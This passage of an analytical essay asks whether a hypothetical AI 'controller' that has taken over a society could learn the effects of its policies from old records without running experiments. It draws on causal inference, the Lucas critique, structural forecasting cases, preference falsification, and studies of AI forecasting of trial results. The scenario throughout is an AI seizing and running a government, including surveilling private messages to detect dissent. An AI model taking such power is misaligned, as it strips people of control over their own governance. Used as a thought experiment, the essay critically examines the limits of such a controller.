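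Transport formulas can also combine old trials with the controller's records under its own rule. Suppose rations reduce unrest partly by relieving hunger, and the only change since the takeover is that each ration relieves less hunger. The old trials show how much unrest follows at each level of hunger, with and without rations. The controller's records show how hungry people are now, with and without rations. Pearl and Bareinboim derive a formula that weights the old experimental results by the new hunger figures, so even records made under a fixed rule are useful. The formula fails if some other factor affects both rations and hunger, for example if tension influences who gets rations and also increases hunger by making shopkeepers close their shops.

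All of these cases concern an old action in a new population. To predict the effect of a new action, the controller must also show that it works through something earlier trials have already changed. Suppose the controller wants to replace rations with cash, and old trials found that a payment led families to eat as much extra food as half a ration would provide. If unrest falls in proportion to food, the payment should have half the ration's effect of −4, or −2. This calculation assumes that cash affects unrest only through food (an exclusion restriction). If some families used the money to support a strike, the payment could reduce unrest by less than predicted, or increase it.

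### When only half of the old equation is known

The controller could recover b, the effect of rations, by combining two sets of records, even if nobody had ever tested rations. Suppose the old government never sent any, and its records show unrest of 12 in tense districts and 2 in calm ones. The difference is the effect of tension alone, so a = 10. The controller's own records give a + b = 6, so b = −4.

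The subtraction works only if tension has the same effect now as it did then. If a is now 7, perhaps because people who expect help are less quick to riot, the true b is −1. The controller's own records would look the same, so it would still calculate −4. Any error in a produces an equal and opposite error in b.

Old data are therefore most useful when they cover several regimes. If tension had added about ten points under four different governments, some harsh and some generous, the controller would have reason to expect a similar effect under its own rule. It would still be extrapolating to a fifth government, but on much better evidence than a single case.

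### What a fixed rule can still reveal

The controller could sometimes learn the effect from its current records. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that the obstacle is a fixed rule, which always leaves a rival account that fits the records as well as the true one. The true account describes how an outcome depends on a person's features and on a prediction about them. Replacing the prediction with the formula that produced it gives the rival account, which depends only on features. In the rations example, the rival account is that a = 6 and b = 0.

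To exclude such rivals, the analyst has to restrict the shapes the relationship could take. The ration example recorded districts only as tense or calm. Suppose the controller instead scores tension t from 0 to 10, and unrest is 2 + t − 4X, where X is now the fraction of a full ration. If the ration grows in proportion to tension, so that X = t/10, unrest rises in a straight line from 2 to 8. The same line would appear if rations did nothing and each point of tension added 0.6 to unrest.

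Now suppose the ration grows with the square of tension, so that X = t²/100. Districts at the two ends of the tension scale still have unrest of 2 and 8. A district in the middle gets a quarter of a ration instead of the half it would get under the proportional rule, and its unrest is 6 instead of 5. If tension's own effect on unrest is linear, the missing quarter ration must have caused the extra point, so a full ration lowers unrest by four points. The controller therefore recovers b = −4 without randomising anything.

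Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove a general version of this result for rules more complicated than the direct relationship between features and outcome. They expect such rules to be common, because modern predictive models are very complex and need not have the same shape as the real relationship. I expect a closer match when a controller designs its rules around how people behave. The conclusion also depends entirely on the effect of tension being a straight line. If that effect levelled off in the right way, the records would be the same even if rations did nothing.

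Old data can also reveal an action's effect when a cutoff determines who receives it. Suppose every district that scores 5 or more gets a full ration and the others get none. Unrest is about 7 just below the cutoff and about 3 just above it. Districts on either side are otherwise nearly alike, so the drop of about four points is the effect of rations. Economists call this method regression discontinuity, and many real policies have cutoffs that allow it. But it measures the effect only in districts near the cutoff, and stopping rations would matter most in the tensest ones. To extend the result to those districts, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues have to assume that features and predictions affect the outcome separately.

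A cutoff could make a lottery unnecessary, but it is weak support for the claim that the controller needs no new exogenous variation, because the cutoff itself supplies some. Near the cutoff, whether a district scores 4.9 or 5.1 has almost nothing to do with how much unrest it would otherwise have. Measurement errors can also supply such variation. If the controller scores tension imperfectly, districts with the same true tension will get different rations by chance, and the controller can learn from those differences if it knows how its errors behave. Better sensors and smoother rules would remove both sources, so in this respect a more precise controller would learn less from its ordinary work.

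Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the theory on census income data with simulated effects of predictions added. When the conditions for identification failed, giving a model the old predictions as an extra input made it worse at forecasting outcomes under a new predictor. When randomness, complexity or cutoffs satisfied the conditions, the extra input kept the forecasts accurate, while models without it became less accurate as predictions affected outcomes more strongly. The researchers still advise against using the method to judge large policy changes, and recommend exploring gradually near the current policy. A controller that followed this advice would change its policy partly to learn.

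### What remains without assumptions

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to show how much the data establish without further assumptions. Suppose earlier governments imposed curfews in 10% of districts, and 20% of those districts saw unrest. The controller wants to know what share of districts would see unrest if it imposed curfews everywhere. The districts that had curfews contribute 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 to the overall rate. Under a curfew, anywhere from none to all of the other 90% could see unrest, so the overall rate lies between 0.02 and 0.92.

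The range is wide because in nine out of ten districts, nobody has seen what a curfew does. More data of the same kind would make the two endpoints more precise but leave them 0.90 apart. For an action that nobody has taken, the range runs from 0 to 1.

The effect of curfews is even less certain, because the controller also doesn't know what would have happened without them in the districts that had them. Suppose 30% of the districts without curfews saw unrest. If no district had a curfew, the overall rate would be between 27% and 37%. Comparing this range with the one for universal curfews shows that universal curfews could lower the rate by as much as 35 percentage points or raise it by as much as 65. For a yes-or-no outcome, the range of possible effects is always 100 points wide and always includes zero. Without assumptions, observational data therefore cannot show whether an action helps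 or harms.

Modest assumptions can narrow the range considerably. If the controller knows that a curfew never causes unrest in a district that would otherwise be quiet, the effect must lie between −35 points and zero. If trials elsewhere justify assuming that between 10% and 40% of the remaining districts would see unrest under a curfew, the rate with universal curfews lies between 0.11 and 0.38. A controller with a vast archive could justify many such assumptions. It would not need an exact number if every value in the range would lead to the same decision.

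The bounds also show that, because positivity fails in the ration example, the record is consistent with any level of unrest in tense districts without food. Old data can fill this gap only for actions that earlier governments took, in the kinds of district where they took them. For other actions or districts, the controller has to extrapolate, and its conclusions are only as reliable as its assumptions.

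### What a competent agent must already know

Arguably, a superintelligence that governs well under many different conditions must already understand what its actions do, so the discussion above would not apply to it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a similar result about an agent that makes decisions in an environment whose conditions may change. If the agent's regret, meaning how far its results fall short of the best possible, stays low across a large enough set of changes, the agent must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever affects its goal. The model becomes exact as regret falls to zero.

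The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. An analyst asks what the agent would do under many mixtures of changed conditions and notes exactly where its decision switches. For example, a doctor who switches drugs once more than 30% of a ward has kidney disease reveals something about how the disease alters the drugs' effects. With enough switching points, the analyst can work out the whole causal structure, including relations between variables that the agent never observes. Richens and Everitt also tried this on 1,000 randomly generated environments, and the models they recovered were more accurate when the agents had lower regret.

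The theorem establishes what a robust agent must know, but not that any particular agent can learn it. Richens and Everitt state that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify, and therefore cannot be robust either. A controller that has seen only data from its fixed ration rule will not become robust to a food shortage through intelligence alone, though it may look competent for years as long as conditions stay the same. If a controller really can handle every change, it has no need of experiments, but its success under one policy is poor evidence that it can.

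The 2024 proof also covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as predictions and diagnoses. This is a serious restriction for an AI whose decisions shape a society. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend further, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that claims it holds "even under mediation", meaning when the agent's decision affects the outcome through the environment.

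Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deal with agents that do act on their environment. They consider agents that can pursue many goals, each made up of a sequence of steps. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, n the greatest number of steps in the goals, and δ the agent's maximum failure rate compared with an ideal agent. Anyone who knows the agent's policy can then work out P with an error of at most

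√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

An agent that does at least half as well as the ideal one on goals of up to 101 steps must therefore have learned any 50% probability to within 10 percentage points. For an event with a probability of 1%, the same formula allows an error of about 2 percentage points, so the agent's estimate could be anywhere from 0 to about 3%. An agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any of these probabilities.

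The proof assumes a finite, fully visible environment whose probabilities do not change over time. Those are demanding assumptions for a society. Richens and colleagues trained their test agents on records of random actions in a small artificial world with 20 states and five possible actions, so the agents had the variation that a controller with a fixed rule lacks. The paper concludes that in domains where an agent cannot feasibly learn the dynamics in advance, "some amount of online learning will be necessary". That learning can go only as fast as the world allows.

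### Two checks against real trials

Researchers have tested whether the necessary assumptions hold in practice by estimating effects from ordinary records and comparing them with the results of randomised trials. The largest such project in medicine is RCT-DUPLICATE. In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023), Shirley Wang, Sebastian Schneeweiss and colleagues used American insurance claims to try to reproduce the results of 32 drug trials. For each trial, they found patients who would have qualified and compared those who had started one treatment with similar patients who had started the other.

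Across all 32 trials, the correlation between the estimates and the trial results was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design the researchers could copy closely and 0.53 for the other 16. The researchers made this split after the fact, so the contrast may be somewhat exaggerated. Even so, the results are good evidence for the replacement claim in one kind of case, the choice between two similar drugs. Doctors often make that choice out of habit or because of what an insurer will pay for, so similar patients end up on different drugs for reasons that have little to do with their health.

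The results for advertising are much less encouraging. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Brett Gordon, Florian Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2019) compared non-experimental estimates with the results of 15 large trials at Facebook. In half of the studies, the estimated increase in purchases was wrong by a factor of three whichever method was used. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Robert Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) made the same comparison with 663 trials and more than 5,000 recorded features of each user. It tested one method based on machine learning and another that matched people with similar chances of seeing the advertisement. The table gives the median increase that each approach attributed to the advertisements.

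| Stage of the outcome | Randomised trials | Machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Facebook resembles a controller more than a doctor does, because its software decides who sees each advertisement partly by predicting who will respond. People who see an advertisement are often more likely to have bought the product anyway than people who do not see it, and adjusting for thousands of recorded features did not remove this difference. Advertising effects are also small, so a modest bias can be larger than the effect itself. A controller might do better when estimating larger effects.

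Unlike these researchers, a controller would know exactly how it had made each decision and could record everything that went into it. That would deal with confounding, but if the controller followed a fixed rule, it would treat everyone with the same recorded characteristics alike, leaving no comparable people who were treated differently. It could use old trials to correct its estimates. The machine-learning estimates are nearly three times too high at the median for early outcomes and almost five times too high for purchases, so a controller with data from all 663 trials could learn to scale such estimates down. The correction would be reliable only while the software kept choosing its audience in the same way, and a controller would have good reason to keep improving the software.

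## Whether people behave the same under new rules

Old evidence can also fail because people change how they act when they see that the rules have changed. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas made this a general objection to the models governments used to compare policies. The objection applies to the second premise of the replacement claim, that relationships still hold after a change of regime.

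### The Lucas critique

Lucas's argument has three premises.

1. An economic model consists largely of relationships that describe people's decisions, such as how much they spend out of a given income.
2. People base these decisions partly on what they expect to happen later.
3. What they expect depends on how the government makes policy, so a new policy changes it.

A change of policy therefore alters the relationships, so a model that holds them fixed will misjudge the new policy, however well it fitted the old one. Lucas accepted that the models of his day forecast the next few quarters well, but he denied that this was any evidence they could compare policies.

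The premises have exceptions. A meal relieves hunger whatever the person eating it expects. People can also take years to notice a new policy, and the old relationships hold in the meantime. Lucas agreed that people usually adapt slowly, but some changes affect behavior at once. If a government announces that a tax surcharge is temporary, people immediately start spending a larger share of what they have left.

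The errors can be large. Economists had estimated the effect of an investment tax credit by treating it as permanent. Lucas calculated the effect if firms knew that the credit came and went, staying off for five years on average and then on for one. Firms would hurry to buy machines while the credit lasted, so switching it on would stimulate about 4.5 times as much investment as the standard method implied.

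His most famous example concerns inflation. Years of high inflation had tended to be years of high output and low unemployment, a pattern called the Phillips curve, and many economists concluded that a government could buy more jobs by accepting more inflation. In Lucas's model, producers see the price of their own good before they know what has happened to prices in general. When their price rises more than they expected, they can't tell whether their good has become more valuable or everything has become dearer, so they produce somewhat more. Over the whole economy,

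output above trend = s × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose s is 0.5 and people have come to expect inflation of 2%. In years when inflation happens to reach 4%, output is 1% above trend, and in years when it falls to zero, output is 1% below. An analyst who assumed this relationship was permanent would predict that holding inflation at 6% would keep output 2% above trend. But once people expect 6%, output returns to trend while inflation stays at 6%.

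The slope s also depends on policy. In the model, s equals β × τ² / (σ² + τ²), where β is how strongly producers respond to a price they believe has risen relative to others, τ² is the variance of relative prices, and σ² is the variance of the general price level. With β = 1 and equal variances, s is 0.5. If erratic policy triples σ², s falls to 0.25, because producers learn that a higher price usually reflects only inflation. Lucas wrote that the models had roughly forecast the start of the inflation of his time but had missed the curve's later shift for the worse.

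Rations could work in the same way. Suppose that each week of food people expect lowers unrest in a tense district by one point, because they could lose that food by rioting. When the old government started sending rations, it kept sending them for about four weeks, so b = −4 in its records. The controller decides each week whether to send rations, so people learn to expect only one week of food. The effect of a ration is now −1, although the food and the people are the same.

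### Modelling the reasons for behaviour

Lucas thought that economists could forecast the effects of new policies if they stopped treating behaviour as fixed and estimated how it varies with the rule that governs policy. For rations, that means finding the effect of one expected week of food and multiplying it by the number of weeks people expect under the new rule. Economists call this kind of model structural. It describes the preferences and constraints behind behaviour, and its builders intend it to hold when policy changes.

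The method works best when people know the rule. If policy follows no announced pattern, outside observers can't tell what people will expect of it. Lucas concluded that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". A controller's apparent advantage over a government is that it can decide every case on its merits, but doing so would make the population harder to predict. Lucas conceded that a person or group with free discretion might run an economy better than any rule could, but added that nobody could ever establish this from data.

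Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, cites three other economists who showed that Lucas's strategy is open to his own critique, because a switch from one rule to another is itself a policy decision that people may have expected. Even if a controller published its rule, people would wonder when it planned to drop it.

### A railway and a school subsidy

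The economist Daniel McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, describes the best-known success of the structural approach. In the early 1970s the San Francisco area was building an electric railway, BART, and planners forecast its traffic by treating flows between city zones rather like gravity between planets. McFadden modelled individual commuters instead. Each way of getting to work receives a score V, which falls with its cost, its travel time and its other drawbacks. The weights come from choices that people already make. The chance that a commuter picks option i is then

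P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σ exp(Vⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the options. Suppose that four people drive for every one who takes the bus, and that existing choices show that a minute lowers the score by 0.04 and a dollar by 0.4. A train that is ten minutes quicker than the bus and two dollars dearer scores 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 relative to it. Since exp(−0.4) is about 0.67, cars, buses and trains share travellers in the ratio 4 : 1 : 0.67, and the train gets about 12% of them. Nobody has yet ridden it.

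McFadden's team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973, made its forecast, and interviewed the 1973 group again in 1975, when the trains were running.

| Journey to work | Actual share in 1975 | McFadden's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.2% | 6.3% |
| Bus | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| Carpool | 21.7% | 22.9% |
| Driving alone | 59.9% | 55.8% |

The official forecast of BART's share had been about 15%. McFadden's was far better, though partly by luck. He admits that his team was to some extent right for the wrong reasons, since it overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus. His forecast for BART missed by only a tenth of a percentage point, but that overstates the method's precision, because his forecast for driving alone missed by 4.1 points, two thirds of BART's share.

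*Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2003) reports a harder test, in which a model had to predict how families would respond to a subsidy that none of the families in its data had yet received. The subsidy came from PROGRESA, a programme Mexico began in 1997 that paid poor rural families whose children attended school. The average payment was about a quarter of a family's income. The government chose at random which of 506 villages would take part during the trial. Todd and Wolpin fitted their model only to data from the villages left out and from the other villages before payments began.

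They could do so because children's wages varied. With a school subsidy of 100 pesos, a family with an income of 1,000 whose child could earn 300 would have 1,100 if the child went to school and 1,300 if the child worked. A family with an income of 1,100 whose child could earn 200 faces the same choice without a subsidy, so its behaviour shows what the first family would do. The full model is far more elaborate, with parents planning births, schooling and work over a lifetime, but its forecast of the subsidy's effect depends on this kind of comparison.

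For children aged 12 to 15 in the subsidised villages, the model came within one percentage point of actual school attendance, which was around 75% for both sexes. The comparison covered only 223 girls and 262 boys, so chance alone would move the actual rates by two or three points, more than the model's error. Most of these children would have gone to school without the money, so the effect of the subsidy is a stricter test than the level of attendance. For girls, one version of the forecast was a gain of 10.1 points, and the trial's estimates ranged from 7.9 to 10.3. For boys, the model implied a similar gain, but the trial's estimates were smaller and mostly indistinguishable from zero. This miss may be partly due to chance, because a wider sample that included landowning families showed gains for boys about as large as for girls. The model did worst with children who had finished sixth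 grade but were behind for their age, overestimating their attendance by seven or eight points.

Todd and Wolpin could then calculate the effects of programmes that the trial had not included. They found that paying nothing for the early grades, which most children finish anyway, and more for the later ones would increase the gain in schooling by about a quarter at the same cost. This is an advantage over experiments, which normally test one or two designs. They also report that an earlier model of the same type, fitted to data from before 1982, was better than a purely statistical model at predicting how workers at one firm would respond to a new retirement bonus.

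The Mexican forecast assumed that a peso of subsidy has the same effect on a family as a peso that a child earns. In *Education Choices in Mexico*, Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010) fitted their own model to data that included the subsidised villages. According to Todd and Wolpin, an earlier version of that model let the two kinds of money have different effects, which required data from the treated families. In this case, the experiment supplied information that the structural forecast had to replace with an assumption.

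### Forecasts that failed

Structural models have also failed on reforms that looked equally ordinary. Before the United States, Canada and Mexico formed the free trade area NAFTA in 1994, economists predicted its effects with models in which households choose what to buy, firms choose how to produce, and prices adjust until markets clear. Kehoe (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models*, found that three of the most prominent models "drastically underestimated" the effect on trade. Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach (2016), in *Quantitative Trade Models*, report that the predictions for separate industries were often negatively correlated with what happened.

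They then took a model that policymakers still used and ran it on four later trade agreements, which gave eight export flows to check. The correlation between predicted and actual growth across industries ranged from −0.36 to 0.27 and averaged about zero. A crude rule did much better, averaging 0.49, and was based only on how much of each industry's trade consisted of goods that the two countries had previously exchanged in tiny amounts. Other events also disturbed trade in those years, but this affected the tests of both methods.

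Countries buy more of their own goods than trade models can easily explain, and the standard models attribute this to a fixed taste for home products. The models therefore implied that goods that hardly crossed the border before a reform would hardly cross it afterwards, yet trade in those goods grew most. The supposed taste was partly a cost of trading, which the reform changed. A controller that relies on deep knowledge of preferences could make the same mistake. Models of the same family had predicted the effects of a Spanish tax reform well, so nobody could have told in advance from their general design which forecast to trust.

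Railway forecasts also have a poor record. Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit* recounts a 1989 review of ten American rail projects built with federal money, in which forecast ridership exceeded actual ridership by 65% on average. In 1995, planners expected 16,500 weekday riders at a new BART station in Millbrae, but fourteen years after it opened there were 7,000, according to *Why was BART's Ridership Forecast for Millbrae Station So Wildly Off-Base?* (Dawid, 2017). These cases are weak evidence against McFadden's method, because the federal government had ranked projects by forecast riders relative to cost, which rewarded optimistic forecasts, and a controller would not be competing for grants. They suggest that his BART forecast became famous partly because accurate forecasts were rare.

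### What a takeover changes

In the successful cases, people had already faced similar trade-offs. BART was new, but commuters had been trading minutes against dollars for years, so their past choices showed how much they valued what it offered. Mexican families had long weighed a child's wages against school. The changes were also small compared with everything that stayed the same. BART carried about 6% of journeys to work. The Mexican subsidy was large for the families who got it, but they kept the same schools, employers and government. If the programme had taken children out of work across the whole country at once, children's wages would probably have risen, and the forecast would also have needed a model of the labour market.

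Much of a controller's daily work, such as changing a bus fare, moving a clinic or increasing a ration by a tenth, would meet these conditions. A good structural model might make thousands of trials unnecessary. The controller could then use the transport formula to apply the results from one district to another.

The takeover itself is different because people have never had to judge how much they value living under this ruler. Suppose the controller knows that each week of food people expect lowers unrest by one point. It still doesn't know how many weeks they will expect from an AI that has never governed before. If they expect ten weeks, unrest falls by ten points. If they suspect that the food will stop as soon as they are quiet, the effect could be close to zero, and if neighbours treat anyone who accepts the food as a collaborator, rations could increase unrest. New governments have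 always faced some of this uncertainty, but people could judge a new king by earlier kings. McFadden notes that people's perceptions are least stable when they choose among unfamiliar alternatives. He thinks that models of self-interest often work because people have learned rules of thumb that keep them from obvious mistakes. People would have had little time to learn such rules in the first months under a controller.

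People would also respond to the controller together. A commuter who dislikes a train fare can take the bus without involving anyone else, but someone who wants to be rid of a ruler has to think about what everyone else will do. Strangers might agree to refuse rations or feed the sensors false readings, which no railway or school programme ever gave them reason to do.

### Hidden preferences

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) modeled this problem to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. Each person has a private opinion of the government and a public one. People are rewarded for publicly supporting either side, and the rewards grow with the number of people on that side, but they lose some self-respect when they profess what they don't believe. Someone who hates the government may therefore support it openly until enough others seem ready to oppose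 it. Kuran calls this preference falsification.

| Open opposition today | Expected opposition needed to start a revolution | Open opposition afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No level is enough | No revolution |
| 0% | More than 50% | 80% |
| 0% | More than 20% | 100% |

All three societies would look equally loyal to anyone who recorded only public behaviour, but the third could collapse after a single rumour. As with the four beliefs about rations, the same record is consistent with several very different predictions about what would happen if something changed.

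Iran fits the pattern. In September 1977 a CIA study judged the Shah's position very secure, but he fled sixteen months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would put it down.

Preference falsification changes what a controller's data mean. Before the takeover, an angry survey answer carries no penalty and may be a fair guide to what a person will do. Afterwards, the same person may expect an angry answer to affect next week's rations. The old relationship between words and actions then breaks down for the reason Lucas gave, and what the controller learned about detecting discontent from decades of surveys and posts becomes less reliable when it most needs to detect it.

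A controller might see through the pretence. Kuran told the magazine Persuasion that there would be no such surprises if people's preferences were written on their foreheads. An AI with access to private messages, purchases and tones of voice could come closer to that than any secret police, and would be far better informed than the CIA was in 1977. But people who know they are being watched learn what gives them away. The controller would also need to know what each person believed about everyone else, since in Kuran's model a revolution can start without any change in private opinions.

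### Whether some parameters are deep enough

Defenders of the replacement claim can answer that human psychology does not change when the ruler does. Fear, trust, pride and loyalty to family influenced people under every earlier government. In a psychological theory that captured these motives properly, a ruler people do not understand and cannot remove would be one more circumstance they respond to. History also contains many changes of regime to learn from, including conquests, coups, occupations and colonial administrations, and a superintelligence could study all of them. Lucas's critique applies to models that leave out how people form expectations, so it would not apply to a model that got this right.

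This answer may be correct, but a good fit to old data can't establish it. The economists who built a taste for home goods into their models also thought they had found something fundamental. In the rations example, an effect of −1 point for each expected week of rations fits the old government's records as well as an effect of −4 points regardless of expectations, because that government always kept rations up for about four weeks. Data from a second government that kept them up for ten weeks would distinguish the two accounts, since the first implies an effect of −10 and the second −4.

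Good evidence for deep parameters would therefore come from many regimes, as it would for the effect of tension. A model fitted to all occupations but one should predict how work, obedience and honesty changed in the one left out, with errors not much larger than those it makes when nothing changes. It should be scored on changes in behaviour, because levels are too easy to predict, as the Mexican attendance rates were. It should also beat crude rules like the one that outperformed the trade models, and failures must count as well as successes.

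Past revolutions are a weaker test of a model's forecasts than they appear to be. Kuran notes that once a regime has fallen, people reveal grievances they had hidden, and almost any writer can then explain why it had to fall. An archive compiled after 1979 is full of anger that nobody could see in 1977. A fair test would give the model only what people had recorded by the day of the forecast, which is hard to arrange for an AI whose training data includes the outcome. Neither BART nor the Mexican programme tested forecasts of regime change, since the same people stayed in charge in both cases.

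A model that passed would correctly describe how beliefs affect behavior, but the controller would still have to find out what people believed about it. It could learn some of this by watching them, though its own fixed rule would limit what it could learn. Suppose that after the takeover, unrest in tense districts with rations settles at 5 instead of 8, while calm districts stay at 2. Fear of the controller may have cut the effect of tension from 10 points to 7 and left b at −4. Or tension may still add 10 points, and people may now expect seven weeks of food, which makes b = −7. If food ran short and the rations stopped, unrest would rise to 9 in the first case and 12 in the second. Even if the controller knew that each expected week of food lowers unrest by exactly one point, it could not tell which case it was in. It could find out by running a lottery that withheld rations from a few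 tense districts.

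## How well AI forecasts the results of experiments

The controller would not need to run its ration lottery if it could forecast the result accurately enough. AI models can already forecast the results of many ordinary trials, and these forecasts are the strongest evidence so far for the replacement claim. They bear mostly on the first premise, that prior data contain enough information about the effects of new actions.

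### Forecasting economics trials

Economists often register a trial before they run it, describing the treatment, the participants and the outcomes they plan to measure. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave such descriptions to six AI models and asked them to forecast the effects. She used only studies whose results came out after a model's training data ended, and the models had no access to the internet. The studies tested programmes such as online buddies for job seekers, a savings programme in Kenya and an AI tutor in Sierra Leone. After she matched forecasts to published results, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained.

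Only 21 of those papers, with 862 questions, appeared late enough to test the newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much an outcome usually varies between people, so on a school test where it is 15 points, the median error would be about 0.8 points.

Forecast errors can be small just because the effects are small, so Vivalt compared the models with two crude rules. One rule always forecasts zero, and the other forecasts the average effect in the other papers. She scored all the forecasts by mean squared error, which weights large errors most heavily. Two papers supply more than two thirds of the 862 questions, so she averaged the errors within each paper and gave every paper equal weight.

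| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Share of the zero rule's error | Error after removing trial noise | Share of the zero rule's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 100% | 0.0383 | 100% |
| Average of other papers | 0.0348 | 87% | 0.0323 | 84% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 75% | 0.0245 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 57% | 0.0149 | 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 53% | 0.0145 | 38% |

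The last two columns correct for chance in the trials. A trial only estimates the true effect, so even a perfect forecast of that effect would usually miss the published figure. Suppose a model forecasts 0.10 and the trial reports 0.20 with a standard error of 0.08. The squared error is 0.0100, but chance in the trial alone would produce 0.0064 on average, which is the square of the standard error. Vivalt subtracts each trial's squared standard error from the squared error of the forecast before averaging. She could do this for 19 of the 21 papers.

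After the correction, Astra's squared error is 38% of the squared error from always forecasting zero, and 45% of that from using the other papers' average. The improvement looks less impressive after taking square roots, with a typical miss of about 0.12 standard deviations compared with a typical effect of about 0.20.

Even so, an average Astra forecast, with an error of 0.12 standard deviations, was roughly as accurate as a simple trial with 276 participants. In these units, the difference between two groups of n people each has a squared standard error of 2/n, which equals 0.0145, or about 0.12 squared, when n is about 138. In the ration example, where unrest has a standard deviation of 3 points, the same accuracy would give b to within about 0.36 points, compared with a standard error of 0.95 for the lottery with forty districts.

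The controller could not assume that a ration forecast would be this accurate, because b = −4 is 1.3 standard deviations, more than six times the typical effect in Vivalt's papers. But the models have done well on some fairly large effects. Four of the 36 papers came out in January 2026, before the period used to test Astra. Comparing Vivalt's totals with and without these four implies that their typical effect was about 0.58 standard deviations and that GPT-5.5 typically missed by about 0.17. Four papers is a very small sample, and one of them, a trial of supervised online lessons in India whose authors call the learning gains "massive", may account for much of this. Still, a model that always guessed near zero would have done badly on these papers.

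### Where the forecasts go wrong

A forecaster is well calibrated if effects it forecasts at about 0.2 turn out to average about 0.2, and if the ranges it gives contain the result as often as it claims. On Vivalt's data, the line of best fit between Astra's forecasts and the results has a slope of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. Vivalt also asked the models for ranges that should contain 80% of results. The ranges from five of the models contained between 75% and 83%, but those from GPT-5.1 contained only 65%.

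Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so a controller could use the width of the range to decide which effects most needed a trial. Width is an imperfect guide, because a model should also give a wide range when the trial is small and its result could easily change by chance. Effects also tended to be harder to predict when the study description was short, although this relationship varied between models and registries.

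A few papers account for much of the error. Leaving out the worst one lowers Astra's mean squared error from 0.021 to 0.018, so that paper contributed roughly a fifth of the total squared error across the 21 papers. If a controller acted on its forecasts, a rare large miss could matter more than many small ones, and an average over papers gives little indication of how bad that miss would be.

The forecasts would prove little if the models had already seen the results. Vivalt searched talks, abstracts and news reports for earlier disclosures of the results, and excluded any paper that had one. She also asked the models to report any results they remembered. They reported none for the papers she kept, but some for papers she had already excluded, so the question could detect at least some leaks. Every model still beat the average-effect rule with up to half of the papers removed, starting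 with the most accurately forecast.

The best evidence that the forecasts don't depend on having seen the results in training comes from GPT-5.1. Its training data ended in September 2024, at least fifteen months before any of the results came out, and it still beat both crude rules. It also did well on the four January papers, with a typical error of about 0.20.

Some study descriptions included results from small pilot trials, which could have revealed the answer. When Vivalt dropped those papers and a few others whose documents had contained concerning numbers, Astra's error was still about half the error from always forecasting zero. The descriptions also contain much human expertise, since researchers had already chosen treatments they thought worth testing and decided how to measure the outcomes.

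A controller could instead average old trials of the same treatment. Vivalt tested this on her own earlier collection of development studies, predicting each study from the others that had measured the same treatment and outcome. The mean squared error was 0.095, but effects in that collection were larger than in Astra's sample. After she scaled them to match, the error fell to 0.035, against Astra's 0.021. Chance could explain the difference (p = 0.12). If the difference is real, the models extract more information from past studies than a simple average of the most similar ones does.

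Nobody knows how much of the remaining error a superintelligence could remove. Astra is a more capable model than Claude Opus 4.6, but their errors are almost identical after correcting for trial noise. That might mean the descriptions and the record lack the information needed to do better. But the comparison covers only 19 papers, so a useful improvement could easily have gone unnoticed.

### When predicting nothing does as well

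Earlier tests used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4's forecasts for one large experiment had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts.

In a much larger test, published in Nature in 2026, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with nearly 120,000 participants in the United States. They had GPT-4 answer the way a variety of Americans might, with and without each treatment, and used the difference between the answers to forecast the treatment's effect. The forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects, even for studies still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended. Correlations were lower for 15 megastudies, which compare many treatments at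 once, but still similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

The forecasts were much worse at predicting the size of effects. The economist Steve Bickley notes in a commentary that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Correlation doesn't measure such errors. If three treatments have effects of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, forecasts of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 correlate with them perfectly, even though each forecast is off by as much as a forecast of zero would be.

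*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) shows how much this matters in the same 70 experiments. Across the 156 comparisons between conditions for which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis, GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.81 with the results, but their squared error was only 10% lower than that of always predicting zero. When Shao and colleagues shrank the forecasts by a factor estimated from the other studies, the reduction rose to 66%. The forecasts contained most of the information about which effects were larger, but putting them on the right scale required results from real experiments. The software that overestimated the effects of Facebook advertisements needed the same kind of correction.

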